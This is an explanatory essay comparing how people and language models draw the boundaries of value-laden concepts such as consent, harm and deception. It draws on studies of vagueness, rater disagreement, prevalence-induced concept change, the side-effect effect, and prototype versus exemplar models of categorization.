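# Do humans and neural networks draw the same boundaries around value-laden concepts?

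## What it means to share a concept's boundary

People and language models both sort cases under words such as *harm*, *consent* and *fairness*. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how similarly they do so, and the best tests are cases on which people themselves hesitate. For example, a tenant lets a man into her flat because he says he has come to read the gas meter. He does read it, but he has also come to value the flat for her landlord, who plans to sell it, and she would have refused to let him in for that. Readers who know English and all these facts will still disagree about whether she consented to his coming in. Some will say she did, since she opened the door to a man whose errand was real, and others will say she did not, since he hid the one thing that would have changed her mind.

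The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that philosophers often treat a concept as a representation that can serve as a word's meaning but is not itself a word. A less demanding definition is enough for comparing people with machines. A judge's concept of consent, for example, is whatever leads that judge, human or artificial, to apply the word to some cases and not to others. The concept's boundary is the line, sharp or blurred, between the cases it covers and those it does not. A borderline case is one on which competent users of the word hesitate or disagree.

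More information can resolve some doubts about a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not just by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index, which may settle the question. An absolute borderline case is one that no inquiry could settle. The tenant's case is plausibly an absolute one, because no further facts about the meter or the landlord would lead the two groups of readers to agree.

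Typicality is how good an example of a category people judge something to be, and it can vary widely among cases that are all clearly inside the boundary. Most English speakers find robins more typical birds than penguins, yet almost everyone classes both as birds. This difference between typicality and membership is central to Hampton (2007), *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*. Even a concept with an exact definition can have better and worse examples. *Prototype theory and the importance of literary form for moral imagination* describes an experiment in which participants rated 2, 4, 8 and 1,000 as more even than 34 or 106. They may have been rating how common the numbers are, or how easy they are to work with. Either way, a spread of ratings does not prove that the boundary is blurred.

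*Consent*, *harm* and *fairness* are also value-laden: applying them both describes a case and evaluates it. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call such concepts thick. Calling an act selfish criticizes it, but also reports that the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree, so not every bad act qualifies. Saying that the tenant consented describes what she did at the door and usually clears the visitor of one kind of wrong. John McDowell argued that the description and the evaluation cannot be separated. An outsider who didn't understand why a community condemns what it calls lewd, he argued, could not use a neutral description to work out which things its members would call lewd. If he is right, a system that had learned only the descriptive regularities behind such a word might match people on familiar cases but differ from them on new ones.

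### Several meanings, or one meaning with a blurred edge

A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings and vague when a single meaning has a blurred edge. *Harmful* is both. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among others. If a newspaper prints a true and embarrassing story about a councillor, one reader may call the story harmful because it damages his name, while another disagrees because nobody was physically hurt. They are using different meanings and can resolve the disagreement by saying which they mean. But if both readers mean emotional harm, they may still disagree about whether one miserable evening is enough, and clarifying the meaning won't resolve this because they already agree on it.

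Psychologists can estimate how much everyday disagreement comes from different criteria and how much from different cut-offs. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) had 250 students decide which of 24 items belonged to each of eight categories, such as sports, tools and vegetables. If all the students judge sports by how strenuous they are and differ only in strictness, those who count darts as a sport will generally count hiking too. If some students accept hiking and reject darts while others do the opposite, the two groups must be using different criteria, perhaps exertion in one group and rules or competition in the other. The statistical model sorts students into groups with a shared criterion and gives each student a personal cut-off within the group. Differences in cut-off alone did not explain the students' answers, which also reflected differences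 in criterion. The same distinction applies when a model and a person disagree about harm, because a model with too strict a cut-off needs a different correction from one that looks for the wrong kind of harm.

Philosophers disagree about whether a verdict on a borderline case can be mistaken at all. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on vagueness allows for permissible disagreement, since different people can set the threshold of a vague word at different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry is stricter, holding that anyone who learns that a case is borderline should lose confidence in either verdict. Epistemicists believe there is a sharp line that nobody can locate. On the permissive view, a model that answers that the tenant consented and a person who denies it may both be using the word properly. On the stricter view, both should hesitate, and full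 confidence in the model's answer would be unjustified even if most people gave the same answer.

### How a language model comes by its concepts

A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. A language model is a neural network that learns, during pretraining, to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. Each error produces a small adjustment. The model learns to use the word "consent" from the contexts in which it appears, such as court reports, novels, medical leaflets and online arguments, without anyone having to supply a definition. Rough category structure seems to form early. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined 57 saved training stages of the open model OLMo-7B and found that its grouping of everyday nouns reached 80% of its final match with human categories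 in about the first tenth of training.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers refine the model for particular tasks, and recent gains in capability come increasingly from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly train models to regulate themselves by written principles containing value-laden terms such as "biased" and "legitimate". These terms therefore appear first in the human writing used to train the model and later in rules for its own conduct.

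As a model processes a text, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can record and compare activations to look for a concept inside the model as well as in its answers.

### Four ways to compare a person with a model

The simplest method is to compare yes-or-no verdicts. Researchers can also ask for graded ratings, such as how fully the tenant consented on a scale from 0 to 100. They can change one feature of the story, such as the visitor's lie, and see whether the person's and the model's answers change in the same way. They can also use representational similarity analysis to test whether the pairs of cases that a person finds similar are also the pairs that produce similar activations in the model. A person and a model can match on any one of these measures but not another.

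Hampton derives both membership verdicts and typicality ratings from a single quantity, the similarity *s* of a case to the concept, whether that means similarity to an average member or to remembered examples. Typicality, T = t(*s*), keeps rising with similarity. Degree of membership, M = m(*s*), can be measured as the share of people who say the case is a member. It stays near 0 at low similarity, climbs through a middle region and levels off near 1. Robins and penguins are both on the upper flat part of this curve, so they get the same verdict but different typicality ratings. The membership curve fitted an older set of judgments on 482 items in 17 categories well.

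Two raters can therefore agree on which items belong to a category and still differ on how typical each item is. Shani and colleagues found a similar gap inside language models. They tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments. When they clustered the models' internal representations of the items, the clusters matched human categories far better than chance. They then measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as *robin* to *bird*, and correlated this closeness with human typicality ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it cannot be used on closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. It also does not show what ratings the models would give if asked.

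A person and a model can give identical ratings to every case and still reach different verdicts. Suppose both rate the tenant's consent at 55. If the person says yes from 50 upwards and the model only from 60, they disagree on this case and on every other case rated at least 50 but below 60. In a machine classifier this cut-off is a setting, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the choice depends partly on utility, meaning how bad each kind of error would be. Measured agreement also depends on how the question is asked. *VAQUUM* (2025) compared how people and models that process both images and text judge vague quantity words such as *few* and *many*. It took the models' judgments from the probability they gave to a sentence, from a score they produced on request and from a multiple-choice test. How closely the models resembled people varied with the method.

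Two judges can also agree on a whole set of cases for different reasons. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values, and recalls an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to snow in the background. The classifier labeled a wolf in snow correctly, but removing the snow changes its verdict and not a person's. A comparable model of consent would respond to whether somebody said yes, while a person might care whether she knew what she was agreeing to. In most everyday stories the two go together, so verdicts and ratings match. They separate in the case of the lie at the tenant's door, where she says yes without knowing what she is agreeing to. Judges can also respond identically to a change and still reach different verdicts. If the lie lowers both judges' ratings by 20 points,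 one may drop from 90 to 70 and the other from 60 to 40, and with a shared cut-off of 50 only the second judge switches to no.

Internal similarity is only loosely tied to behaviour. Suppose a network represents each case by two numbers and weighs them to reach an answer. Case A is (1, 1) and case B is (1, −1). One common measure of similarity multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, which here gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the cases look unrelated. Doubling the first number for every case and halving its weight leaves every answer unchanged, but A becomes (2, 1), B becomes (2, −1), and their similarity rises to 4 − 1 = 3.

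*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) showed that outputs and internal representations can vary independently in networks with two linear layers. Such a network turns an input *x* into activations W₁*x* and then into the output W₂W₁*x*. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged but generally changes the similarities between activations, unless Q only rotates or reflects them. One network in the paper solved its task perfectly while its internal representations traced the shape of an elephant. Conversely, networks with the same activations can produce different answers if their later weights differ. Language models are neither linear nor two layers deep, but simulations in nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. However, networks that had to keep working when noise disturbed their weights could not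 use arbitrary representations and needed ones that reflected the task.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which two networks are representationally similar when they are similar on the task of reconstructing the entire input. Similarity in this sense does guarantee similarity on every task whose answer the input determines. But the guarantee concerns the information that the activations preserve, and two judges with the same information about the tenant can still interpret it differently.

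### Ninety clear cases and ten at the edge

Most published comparisons report a single overall agreement figure, which can hide disagreement at the boundary. For example, two judges might assess 100 cases of possible consent, agreeing on all 90 clear cases and none of the 10 borderline ones. Their overall agreement would be 90%. If one of them had tossed a coin for each borderline case, they would have agreed on about five of the ten, raising the overall figure to about 95%. Going from no agreement to full agreement on the borderline cases changes the overall figure by only ten points. Adding 900 clear cases on which the judges agree would shrink that range to one point, and they would score 99% while still disagreeing on every borderline case.

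Correcting for chance does not remove the problem. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected if the two judges' answers were unrelated. Suppose each judge says yes to half of the 100 cases. Then *e* is 0.5 and κ is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8, which researchers normally read as strong agreement. If each judge says yes to five of the ten borderline cases, κ for those cases alone is (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1, the worst possible score.

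Frontier models show a related pattern on a task that doesn't involve values. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compared expert lexicographers with models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 on which sense of a word a sentence uses. With coarse senses, the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (κ = 0.812 and 0.805). With the much finer senses of the WordNet dictionary, agreement was lower in both cases, and lower between experts and models (κ = 0.551) than between experts (κ = 0.600).

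People do not always categorize things consistently. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) had 60 students make the same 132 category judgments, such as whether chess is a sport, in two separate sessions, and the students frequently changed their answers. It would be odd to expect a model to match a person's answers more closely than the person matches their own earlier ones. For borderline cases, a fairer target is the spread of human answers. If six people in ten say that a tenant consented, a model that says so every time agrees with the majority but draws a sharper line than people do.

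## How people draw the edges of value-laden concepts

People disagree about category membership mostly over middling examples. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton undergraduates whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then asked them again some weeks later. The students agreed with each other, and with their earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They split over items such as bookends, and many changed their answers between sessions. Verheyen and colleagues report that, across the whole list, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh repeated the study in 2006 and found 19% and 10%.

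These averages include many easy items. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, re-examined 482 of the items and found that 324, about two thirds, had been accepted by more than 5% but fewer than 95% of the students. The list mixed obvious members with doubtful ones and obvious outsiders, so this share can't be generalized to English vocabulary. Hampton also notes that individuals tended to change their minds about the same items that divided the group. Students with sharp but different boundaries would disagree with one another without changing their own answers.

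In Verheyen and colleagues' own two-session study, which used mostly borderline items, at least one student changed their answer on 124 of the 132 items. The eight exceptions included goldfish as fish, tennis as a sport and people as things to rescue from a burning house. Some of the changes could be due to students feeling stricter or more lenient in one session, but the statistical model placed 73% of the students under a different criterion in the second session for at least one of the six categories. For example, a student might judge sports by exertion one month and by competition the next.

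### Many versions of one word

Concepts such as furniture and fish carry little evaluation. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues included a more contested subject by studying concepts of American politicians as well as animals. They gave each of 1,799 people a single target, such as a finch, and asked which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more like it. Everyone answered 36 such questions twice and repeated their own answer 88% of the time. The researchers then grouped people who answered alike, using a method that adds a group only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. They estimated how many versions of each concept their sample had missed with a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species.

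"Latent Diversity in Human Concepts" (Marti et al., 2023) concludes that people hold at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of even a common noun's meaning. Two randomly chosen people had a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a version for an animal, depending on the animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. People were mostly unaware of these differences and tended to guess that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did.

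Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, which they interpret to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The figure is hard to interpret because the statistic cannot be a plain rate of matching answers. If a share *p* of people pick one of two options, two people drawn at random match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%, yet the paper gives values as low as 33% for single concepts.

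People with different versions of a concept may still draw the same boundary around it. For example, two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same birds as finches. A follow-up experiment came closer to measuring boundaries by asking 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features. Most agreed that seals are slippery, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. This may not be because *graceful* is evaluative, since most people also agreed that Donald Trump is not humble, and *humble* is evaluative too. The study was not designed to compare evaluative and non-evaluative adjectives.

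Individual differences of this sort are fairly stable. Hampton and Passanisi had people rate, on two occasions, how typical items were of their categories and how important features were to those categories. On both tasks, people's ratings matched their own earlier ratings better than they matched other people's.

### When the bad cases become rare

The boundary can also shift with what a person has just seen. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 48 Harvard students 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and asked whether each person was a threat. The faces came from a series of 60 that shaded gradually from not very threatening to very threatening. For some students, half the faces came from the threatening end throughout. For the rest, that share fell in steps after the first 200 faces, to 6%. Unlike the students who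 saw a constant mix, these students started to identify as threats some faces that they had earlier judged not to be threats.

The researchers then tried the same thing with ethics. They wrote 381 short proposals for experiments on adult volunteers and had online raters score, from 1 to 7, whether each should go ahead. Proposals averaging above 6 counted as ethical, those at 4 or below as unethical, and the rest as ambiguous. In one ambiguous proposal, participants receive a plant that causes itching and are told it is a natural remedy for itching. In one unethical proposal, they lick frozen human faeces. A new group of 84 students played members of a review board and approved or rejected 240 proposals each. For about half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to roughly 4%, and these students were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals by the end. The other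 students treated ambiguous proposals the same way throughout.

Levari and colleagues found the effect hard to eliminate. In a version with dots ranging from purple to blue, it persisted despite an explicit warning that blue dots would become rarer and despite an instruction to stay consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent students weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Making blue dots more common reversed the effect, shrinking students' concept of blue. The team ran all these checks on dots, so it remains unknown whether a review board that had been warned would drift as far. Ammalainen and Eppinger report in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, do not show the effect at all.

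A leading explanation is range–frequency theory, according to which people judge a case partly by where it lies between the mildest and most extreme cases they have seen, and partly by how many of those cases it outranks. Suppose faces are evenly spread on a threat scale from 0 to 100. A face at 45 is 45% of the way along the range and outranks 45% of the faces, so weighting the two equally gives it a score of 0.45. If only 6% of faces are above 50 and the rest are evenly spread below it, the range stays the same, but the face now outranks about 85% of the others (0.94 × 45/50) and its score rises to about 0.65. Someone who calls a face threatening when it scores above 0.5 would now call this one threatening, even though their cut-off is the same.

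The theory also predicts that if a few extreme faces stretched the range to 200, the same face would be only 22.5% of the way along it, and its score would fall back to about 0.54. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), describe a later experiment by Levari that fits this prediction, in which extending the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the shift. They also cite a result that the theory explains poorly. In judgments of body size, the shift seems to occur for women's bodies but not for men's, which suggests that social expectations affect how far a boundary moves.

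Feedback can reverse Levari's pattern, in which people apply a category more broadly as its members become scarce. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When they were told after each image whether they had been right, they became less willing to report disease when it was scarce. Without feedback, their judgments leaned slightly towards Levari's pattern, but not by a statistically reliable amount. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one item to the next, on numbers with correct labels. When one category became scarce, the network missed 39% of that category's members, whereas people in Levari's studies had erred the other way. But the network had learned from correct answers, and people who get correct answers also become stricter. The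 experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a language model would behave after reading a long run of mild cases.

Whether widening is a mistake depends on the concept. Gilbert gave the Harvard Gazette (2018) the example of an emergency-room doctor, who should see a broken arm at once on a quiet day but make it wait when gunshot victims fill the room. *Urgent* is a comparative word, so what counts as urgent should change with the other cases. Levari and colleagues contrast such words with *assault*, which should not come to include jaywalking because violent crime has fallen. Participants on a review board should also keep a fixed standard, since the itching plant is no worse when it follows a run of harmless proposals. The same may be true of people who label text for AI companies. If they drift like Levari's students, their verdict on a borderline message will depend partly on the other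 messages in the queue that day.

### Concept creep

Boundaries also move over decades. Levari and colleagues mention that a 1960 dictionary defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, and that people now sometimes use the word for asking someone where they are from. The psychologist Nick Haslam named this kind of change in *Concept Creep* (2016), which studied the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice in psychology. He distinguished horizontal creep, in which a concept spreads to new kinds of cases, from vertical creep, in which it spreads to milder ones. For example, early researchers on bullying studied children who repeatedly and deliberately mistreated a weaker child. The concept later spread horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to mistreatment that wasn't repeated.

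The change Haslam describes resembles the laboratory effect, since milder examples come to count in both, but this does not establish a common cause. Levari's students each shifted within one sitting, whereas much of the change Haslam describes happened between generations, or when a committee rewrote a diagnostic manual. For the laboratory effect to explain that change, severe cases must also have become rarer before the wider usage spread, which needs checking separately for each concept.

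Critics also object to the word *creep* because it suggests that the old boundary was the right one. Courts once refused to treat forced sex within marriage as rape, and few people would now call its inclusion an inflation of the concept. Haslam has said that creep can be good or bad, and Levari and colleagues explicitly take no side. There is also evidence against a general slide towards milder cases. Xiao, Baes and colleagues, including Haslam, traced the words that appear near *anxiety* and *depression* in several decades of text (2023). They expected these words to become less severe over time, but found that they became more severe.

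This history matters for language models whichever side is right, because their training text contains both the older and the newer uses of *bullying*, often without dates. A single human reference group will usually follow only one of them.

### The chairman and the environment

Value judgments can affect how people apply a word that seems purely descriptive, such as *intentionally*. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care about the environment and only wants the profit. The company goes ahead, and the environment is harmed. The second version is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Of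 those who read the first version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

This pattern, called the side-effect effect, is robust. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 2* (2018), a replication project with participants in dozens of countries, and found the effect at least as strong as Knobe had. Researchers have instead debated what causes it.

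Knobe thinks moral judgment is part of how people ordinarily apply the concept of intentional action. In later work he suggested that the boundary of the concept moves because the attitude required depends on the act, so that indifference is enough when a side effect is bad, but a good one requires some desire for it. Other psychologists think people extend the word "intentionally" beyond its usual meaning because they want to blame the chairman, which would make the asymmetry a bias. Adams and Steadman proposed in 2004 that the asymmetry comes from conversation, where people avoid saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally because it sounds like excusing him.

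A simple desire to blame does not easily explain another of Knobe's cases. A businessman in Nazi Germany makes a change to his company that, as a side effect, violates a racial identification law. People tend to say that he violated the law intentionally, though they presumably do not blame him for it. They are less inclined to say that a man intentionally fulfilled the law when his change had that side effect instead. Breaking a rule, even an evil one, seems to be enough for people to call a side effect intentional.

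Some explanations leave out evaluation. Edouard Machery argued in 2008 that people treat the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and call accepted costs intentional. In his vignette, which involves nothing immoral, a thirsty man orders the largest smoothie in the shop. If he learns that it now costs a dollar more and says he doesn't care, nearly everyone says he paid the extra dollar intentionally. If he learns that it comes in a free commemorative cup and says the same, fewer than half say he got the cup intentionally. Chandra Sripada's explanation is that a chairman who cares nothing for the environment expresses his values when he damages it, but not when he happens to improve it.

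People may also mean different things by *intentional*. Nichols and Ulatowski reported in 2007 that there are stable individual differences in how people interpret the word in these stories. The group percentages would then combine several concepts, as Marti's results suggest they might. A model that reproduced Knobe's figures would match the human pattern of verdicts, but researchers would need cases such as the smoothie and the Nazi law to find out whether it reached those verdicts for the same reason people do.

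### Who is in the panel

Groups of people can differ as well as individuals. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built the *DICES Dataset* (2023) to show such differences in judgments of whether a chatbot's replies are safe. They collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. DICES has 123 American raters for each of 350 conversations, recruited to balance gender, age and ethnicity, and about 70 American and Indian raters for each of another 990. It keeps every answer along with the rater's background, whereas developers often use only a handful of raters and keep just the majority label.

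With enough answers, researchers can test whether members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues did this in *GRASP* and found that some groups of raters had significantly different perspectives from the others. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain all disagreement about safety, and a developer who discards minority answers as errors may be discarding one group's view.

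The majority label can depend on who is recruited. For example, if 70% of one group and 40% of another consider a conversation unsafe, a panel drawn four-fifths from the first group will call it unsafe by 64% to 36%. With the proportions reversed, the panel will call it safe by 54% to 46%. A model trained on one panel's majority label would look mistaken to most of the other panel.

### How much agreement to ask for

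Because people disagree, no model can agree with all of them. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could reach against a given set of human answers. If 60% of people say that a case involves consent, two people drawn at random give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always answers yes matches a random person 60% of the time, more often than another person would, and no fixed answer could do better. For yes-or-no verdicts on a single case, the ceiling is therefore the percentage of people in the majority. Over a whole test, it is the average of these percentages, so clear cases can dominate it just as they dominate overall agreement.

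The accuracy of a model built to predict one person is also limited, because people contradict themselves. Marti's participants repeated their answers 88% of the time. If each had a settled view on every question but gave the opposite answer at random with probability *e*, two answers to the same question would match with probability (1 − e)² + e². A match rate of 88% implies that *e* is about 6%, so a model that predicted every settled view correctly would still match only about 94% of the answers.

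When people rate cases on a scale, researchers usually correlate a model's scores with the average human rating. The ceiling on this correlation is the square root of the averages' reliability, which measures how closely a new group of similar raters would reproduce them. For example, a reliability of 0.81 allows a correlation of at most 0.9. Adding raters raises the ceiling by making the averages more reliable, even if people disagree as much as before. A case that everyone rates 4 out of 7 has the same average as one that half the raters put at 1 and half at 7, so a model can reach the ceiling without distinguishing the two cases.

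The ceiling also depends on what information the model has, because some disagreement that looks like noise comes from differences between groups of raters that the test did not record. In the invented safety example, a panel drawn equally from the two groups would call the conversation unsafe by 55% to 45%, so a single answer can match at most 55% of raters. A model given each rater's group could answer "unsafe" for the first group, matching 70% of its raters, and "safe" for the second, matching 60%, for an overall match of 65%.

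### Majority, spread or considered verdict

The ceiling limits how well a model can match people, but it doesn't determine which human boundary the model should match. The majority's verdict is the easiest to collect and gives a usable answer in every case. However, it gives a 51% majority the same label as a 99% one, and it can change depending on who is on the panel.

Matching the spread of answers preserves that information but lowers agreement with individual people. If 60% of people say yes to a case, a model that says yes 60% of the time reproduces the human distribution but matches a random person only 52% of the time, while a model that always says yes matches 60% of the time. A test can avoid this conflict by asking the model to estimate what share of people would say yes, and leaving the decision about how to act to a separate rule. The estimated share suits a comparison of concepts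 but is a less satisfactory guide to conduct, since the spread includes slips, drift and the influence of whatever the raters had just been reading.

The considered verdict is what people would say once they knew the facts, had compared similar cases and had time to think. For some purposes it is the better target. The students whom Levari paid to be consistent still let their boundary drift, so a model that copied the drift would be copying something they had tried to avoid. But reflection does not always produce a single verdict. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) found that people's rankings of treatments by how ethical they were could reverse depending on how the question was asked. People gave more weight to numerical information when they compared treatments side by side, and more to qualitative information when they rated treatments or considered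 them separately. Comparing cases is a large part of careful thought, but here it changed which information people relied on. The study concludes that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot. If so, there may be no settled verdict for a better questionnaire to find, and the boundary will depend partly on the procedure used to measure it.

For testing whether a model shares a human concept, the spread of people's answers is the most defensible of these targets, provided that researchers collect it under a fixed procedure and report it by group. Deciding how a model should act requires a further choice that survey answers cannot settle. In Knobe's chairman case, the majority says that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and the spread is 82 to 18. The considered verdict depends on an unresolved dispute. If the asymmetry between harm and help belongs to the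 concept, a model should reproduce it, but if people are only stretching the word "intentionally" to blame the chairman, they might withdraw it on reflection.

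## Prototypes, exemplars and rules as accounts of a boundary

Percentages such as those for Knobe's chairman show where people draw a boundary, but not how they arrive at it. Psychologists have proposed three main accounts. A person may apply a rule, compare the case with the category's average member, or compare it with particular members they remember. The three accounts usually predict the same judgments about familiar cases and different judgments about unusual ones.

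On the rule account, a category has a definition, a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. For deception, the rule might be that one person deliberately gets another to believe something false. Applying a rule to a new case doesn't require comparing it to old ones, and the boundary is blurred only where the rule's words are vague, as *deliberately* is. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, recall Wittgenstein's objection that many categories have no such definition. Card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in overlapping ways but share no obvious defining feature.

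The prototype account replaces the definition with an average. Each case becomes a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the prototype is the average of the members' points. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

s = exp(−c·d)

Here d is the distance and c sets how steeply similarity falls. If c is 1, each extra unit of distance cuts similarity to about 37% of what it was. With two categories, the probability of sorting a case into A is A's share of the total similarity:

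P(A) = exp(−c·d_A) / [exp(−c·d_A) + exp(−c·d_B)]

where d_A and d_B are the distances from the case to the two prototypes.

In the exemplar account, people compare a new case with remembered members of each category instead of an average. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the best-known early version in 1978, for cases described by yes-or-no features. In their context model, each mismatch multiplies similarity by a number below 1. If that number is 0.2 for every feature and a new case differs from a remembered member in two features, their similarity is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The model adds up the new case's similarities to all the remembered members of A, does the same for B, and again takes A's share of the total.

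Robert Nosofsky extended this in 1986 to features that vary by degree. In its basic form, his generalized context model is

P(A) = Σ exp(−c·d(x, a)) / [Σ exp(−c·d(x, a)) + Σ exp(−c·d(x, b))]

where x is the new case and the sums run over every remembered member a of A and b of B. The distance d(x, y) = Σ wₖ|xₖ − yₖ| adds up the differences on each feature k, weighted by how much attention the person pays to it. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, a mismatch on a yes-or-no feature multiplies similarity by exp(−c·wₖ), which is Medin and Schaffer's rule.

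### A seller who warms the engine

An invented example shows how far the two similarity models can diverge. Suppose a single line measures how little a person selling a used car relies on words. Category A, deception, has four remembered members. Three are sellers at 0 who falsely said that the car had never been in a crash. The fourth, at 6, said nothing and parked the car over the oil it had leaked. Category B, fair reticence, has two members. One seller, at 4, declined to explain why he was selling, and another, at 5, did not mention that a garage down the road was cheaper. A new seller, at 6.5, says nothing but runs the engine before the buyer arrives to hide a fault that shows only when the engine is cold.

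The average deception is at (0 + 0 + 0 + 6)/4 = 1.5 and the average reticence at 4.5, so the new case is 5 units from the first and 2 from the second. With c = 1, the prototype model gives

P(A) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻²) = 0.0067 / 0.1421 ≈ 0.05.

For deception, the exemplar model adds three weak similarities to the spoken lies and one strong similarity to the hidden oil, which gives 3e⁻⁶·⁵ + e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.611. For reticence, the sum is e⁻²·⁵ + e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.305. The exemplar model therefore gives deception a probability of 0.611/0.916 ≈ 0.67, whereas the other model gives a probability close to 1 that the seller was merely reticent.

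The prototype model puts the boundary at 3, halfway between the two averages, and classifies everything above it as reticence, even the oil case at 6, which is labelled as deception in the model's own data. The exemplar model classifies cases as reticence only between about 2.4 and 5.6, and as deception on either side. Without the stored oil case, its probability that the warm engine case is deception would drop from 0.67 to about 0.01. The rule about deliberately causing a false belief would still classify the warm engine case as deception.

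The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of model. Suppose the judge also notices whether a seller takes active steps to mislead, and this separates all the deceptions from all the reticent sellers by 4 units on a second dimension. If we add the differences on the two dimensions, the new case is still 5 units from the average deception but is now 6 from the average reticence. The prototype model now gives deception a probability of about 0.73. So a judge who seems to lack the right memories may instead be attending to the wrong feature.

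### Which account fits people

Zubek and Kuncheva describe early laboratory experiments in which participants usually learned to tell two artificial categories apart by two to four yes-or-no features. Exemplar models matched the participants' answers better than prototype models did. Prototypes also ignore how much the members of a category vary. Watermelons vary more in size than basketballs, so a sphere halfway between the two typical sizes is more likely to be a watermelon, but the average sizes alone don't reveal this.

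J. David Smith and John Paul Minda objected in 2000 that the artificial categories were unlike natural ones. More than 30 experiments had used the same design, with five members of one category, four of the other and seven further items to sort. Because the categories had so few members, several of them ambiguous, participants had little to average into a prototype and good reason to memorize each item. In one such experiment, only 36 of 96 people sorted all nine training items correctly even once in 32 attempts.

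People also differ in how they sort. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, the prototype model best fitted 41 of 71 participants and the exemplar model 14, although the researchers had expected memory for specific events to dominate. Both models fitted one participant equally well, and neither reliably fitted the other 15. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes an intermediate model, the Varying Abstraction Model, in which some remembered members merge into local averages and others stay separate. It could keep one average for spoken lies and a separate memory of the hidden oil.

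### Moral principles as regions of a space

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built a general theory of conceptual spaces on the same geometry. In this theory, a concept is a region of a space in which distance represents dissimilarity. In colour space, for example, light blue is near ice blue and far from mahogany red. *Cheaper Spaces* describes the usual way of finding the regions, a Voronoi tessellation. Researchers place the prototypes in the space and assign every point to the nearest one. The borders are the points where the simple prototype model gives two categories equal probability.

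The philosopher Martin Peterson (2017), who credits Gärdenfors as his inspiration, applied this geometry to ethics. Each point is a situation that calls for a moral choice, and each region belongs to one of five principles for judging technology: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Each principle has paradigm cases, situations it clearly governs. A new situation falls under the principle whose paradigm case it most resembles.

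If each principle has only one paradigm case, every border is sharp, but using several allows for borderline cases. Suppose autonomy has paradigm cases at 0 and 2 on a line, and fairness has them at 8 and 10. Choosing one from each principle gives four pairs, with borders at their midpoints, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A situation at 4.5 is on the autonomy side of three of the four borders, so autonomy applies to it to degree 0.75. Verheyen and Égré (2018), in *Typicality and graded membership*, tried a related refinement on dimensional adjectives, a class that includes *tall*. Letting some prototypical instances be more typical than others significantly improved their predictions of how far a word applied.

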